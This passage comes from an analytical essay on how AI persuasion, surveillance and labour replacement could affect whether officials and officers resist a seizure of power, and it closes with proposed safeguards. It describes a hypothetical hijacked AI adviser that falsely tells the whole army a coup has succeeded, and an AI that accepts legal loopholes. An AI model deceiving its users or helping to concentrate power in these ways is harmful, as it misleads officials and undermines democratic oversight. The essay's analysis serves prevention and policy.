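The second premise rests mainly on comparisons between cases, such as the 40 crises studied by Croissant and colleagues, where even the best simple rule for predicting repression was wrong about a third of the time. But those crises were mass protests. The attempted seizures of power in Brazil and South Korea are more relevant here, and in both countries senior officers responded differently to the same leader. The premise is probably true of some officials, and that may be enough if they hold the right posts.

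In an established democracy, the number may be very small. According to Forethought, military coups are rare there because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Messages could in principle weaken that expectation, but a few alarming ones on the night of a coup would have to outweigh the years of experience that support it.

For the third premise, we have good evidence that messages sometimes work, even when people risk their lives by acting on them, as Samir Tarhouni's colleagues and the fighters of the Lord's Resistance Army did. But we can't infer from either case how many generals or ministers someone could persuade this way.

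The fourth premise has the most experimental support, but nearly all of it comes from experiments in which members of the public talked to strangers. An AI's strongest competition for a general's trust, however, would probably come from his colleagues.

AI might also help a plotter with planning rather than persuasion. Davidson told AXRP in 2025 that experiments on persuasion had surprised him, but that he expected skill at political strategy to develop later. A model can learn what people find convincing from many conversations, whereas the results of a political plan take a long time to appear and have many causes. If AI becomes very good at strategy, experiments on persuasion will have left unmeasured much of what it could do for a plotter.

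### When the other side has AI too

Even if an AI is more persuasive than any human, the plotters' opponents may have one too. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand 2026), a podcast conversation, discusses research in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences and other research in which they durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. An officer who received an alarming report about other garrisons could similarly ask an AI whether it was plausible.

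But *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on two sets of experiments, confirms that defenders cannot rely on the truth being more persuasive. Their advantage would have to come from someone checking the claims in time.

The number of people each side needs also matters. If a plot needs five officials to go along, its opponents need to keep only one of them. But if any one of five garrison commanders could supply enough troops, the opponents have to keep all five. Suppose each commander has a 10% chance of joining, independently of the others. The chance that at least one joins is then 41%, and it rises to 67% if persuasion raises each commander's chance to 20%. In a plot that needs all five, the same change leaves the chance that they all join below 0.1%. A modest advantage in persuasion could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how a country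 distributes authority.

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson gave two reasons why opponents might be unable to use their own AI to stop a seizure of power. If a few people control the best systems, the opponents' AI may be much weaker. Or the president may control the machines themselves, such as the army's robots. An opponent's AI could recommend against deploying the robots, but it would have no authority to prevent their deployment.

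The fifth premise is the least certain, because no study has measured AI's net effect on a struggle for power when both sides use it. Whether the premise holds also depends on who attempts the seizure. A president who wants to stay in office illegally starts with the government's information and machines, while junior officers plotting against him would probably have worse AI.

### How AI could change the stakes

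If interests decide elites' choices, AI persuasion may be little cause for worry, but AI could also change what people gain and lose, which is a separate reason to worry.

Surveillance is the most obvious way AI could deter defection. Forethought expects cheap AI labour to let governments use legal powers they now lack the staff to exercise, including by watching more people and selectively prosecuting opponents. This raises the loss from a failed defection in the threshold formula. If surveillance makes punishment so certain or severe that an officer's loss rises from 8 to 24 while his gain stays at 8, his threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Surveillance might also protect a government from plotters in the army, but it would not restrain a president who used it to seize power.

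AI could also give elites a financial reason to stay loyal. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, summarises Hadshar's argument that enormous returns to capital might make many existing elites richer and so less inclined to resist. A minister with shares in the companies that benefit could decide that resistance isn't worth it without believing anything false.

Replaceability instead makes each refusal less damaging to the ruler. In the earlier example of ten officers, the one with a threshold of 0.50 defected after six others had. Suppose AI systems can do half of what each officer's troops did, so that each defection raises the ruler's chance of falling by five percentage points instead of ten. Even if all nine of his colleagues defect, that chance is only 45%, so the officer stays, although his values, his stakes and his opinion of the ruler haven't changed.

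The same reasoning applies to the public. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people have leverage over a government because they can withhold their labour. If AI does most of the work, a general strike will hurt a ruler less, and officers will have less reason to think a protest movement can bring him down.

Elites do, however, have a structural reason to resist such a ruler early. Forethought warns that once he is secure, he could replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems. His promises of future office and money would then be worth little, because he would no longer need the people he made them to. Geddes thought party officials stay united because they do best by holding office together, but that reason disappears if the leader can run the country without them. Pointing this out to them would be the kind of persuasion Schmitter recommended, aimed at the interests they already have.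 But a minister who thinks the ruler will win anyway might still cooperate and hope to be the last one replaced.

### Advisers that many officials share

An official has reason to distrust a message from a plotter, but the same message might influence him more if it came from an AI adviser he had used successfully for years. Hewitt, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat persuasion and "cognitive offloading", in which people leave their thinking to AI, as separate ways AI could make people's beliefs less accurate. An official who routinely leaves his thinking to AI may never consider the argument at all. The experiments in which a warning halved an AI's effect are a poor guide to how he would respond, because their participants had no history with the chatbot.

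In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the army relies on the same AI for strategic advice. High-ranking plotters hack it, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and has effectively succeeded. If a general doubted the report and called his colleagues, they would confirm it, because the AI had told them the same thing. The AI would work much like a captured radio station, except that officers would be used to trusting it.

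This requires many officials to depend on very few systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites 2025 figures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that failures in these services could affect many companies at once. Armies are not ordinary customers, and three providers are much safer than one if their systems fail independently. But the figures show how quickly many organisations can come to share a few suppliers.

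Sceptics can reply that politicians have always had unreliable advisers. Some generals exaggerate military threats and some economists have political leanings, but democracies survive because leaders hear from several people and make up their own minds. An AI adviser might be no worse. However, an AI may do much more than a human adviser, such as choosing which documents a minister sees, summarising them and drafting the reply. The minister might never see the evidence that the advice was wrong. Hadshar expects even journalists and courts to need AI to filter information, because it will arrive too quickly for them to keep up otherwise.

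Much of this disagreement depends on whether officials will still be able to check what the AI tells them. If a minister understands the subject and has a second source, a biased AI is probably manageable, and the debate experiments suggest that a second AI could help. If events are moving too fast for him to follow, he may have to accept the advice or do nothing. This danger is plausible even if AI isn't extraordinarily persuasive, but no experiment has tested it by following officials who relied on an AI for years and then received false advice in a crisis.

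### Safeguards

If stakes and institutions determine whether elites defect, the priority is to ensure that seizing power still requires the consent of many people who can refuse without losing too much. Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or several senior officials could have to approve orders to a large group. Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several independent developers and giving autonomous weapons an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. More tentatively, it suggests a rule that fully autonomous weapons must never fire on a country's own citizens.

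Competition between countries makes such rules harder to keep, since each government may fear falling behind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that countries might insist that their adversaries keep human control of their military systems. If both sides did, neither would have to choose between a safer chain of command and a faster army.

Dispersing authority is not enough if the people who hold it all depend on the ruler. Requiring five officials' signatures instead of one does little more to protect a country if the president chose all five from his own family, or can ruin any of them. Their pay, promotion and safety after leaving office would have to be independent of whether he stays in power. Dividing the security forces can also backfire, as it did for Ben Ali. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that access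 to AI is not safe merely because many people have it, or because few do.

Someone who thinks beliefs determine whether elites defect will care more about what officials can find out during a crisis. According to Qureshi's summary, Hadshar favours giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI, so that the executive isn't the only one with it. In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026), she argues that control of information has mattered in past coups, and that AI could help people understand their situation better than they ever have. Forethought wants developers to train AI never to influence users without their knowledge. It also recommends making strong persuasive and strategic abilities widely available, so that nobody has exclusive access, but it recognises that this could be destabilising if AI became extremely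 persuasive.

Good information helps only if an official has time to use it. Commitments made beforehand may work faster. If every officer knows that troops may not enter parliament without a particular authorisation, each can refuse without working out who is winning, and each has more reason to expect the others to refuse. Such a commitment makes an officer harder to persuade, but this is an advantage only if it is the right commitment, since an officer who has resolved always to obey the president will be just as hard to talk out of helping him seize power.

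Governments could try to build similar commitments into military AI by training it to refuse unlawful orders. But plotters would then have to persuade the AI, which would bring back a version of the first premise. Forethought worries that an AI trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a legal loophole that no human officer would take seriously, and that plotters could use their own powerful AI to search for one. This is a reason to have independent groups test such systems thoroughly before an army uses them, and to keep people in the chain of command.

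Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote the report together, disagree somewhat about priorities. Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson on people's ability to understand what is happening, and on economic power. According to Qureshi, she thinks audits for secret loyalties are useful but narrow, and might move the risk from one actor to another. For instance, an audit that stopped the head of an AI company from controlling the army's robots would not stop a president whom those robots openly obeyed.

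The two kinds of safeguard also depend on each other. A rule that five officials must approve an order is much weaker if all five ask the same AI whether to approve it. And an official with excellent information can do little to stop an order that no longer needs his approval.
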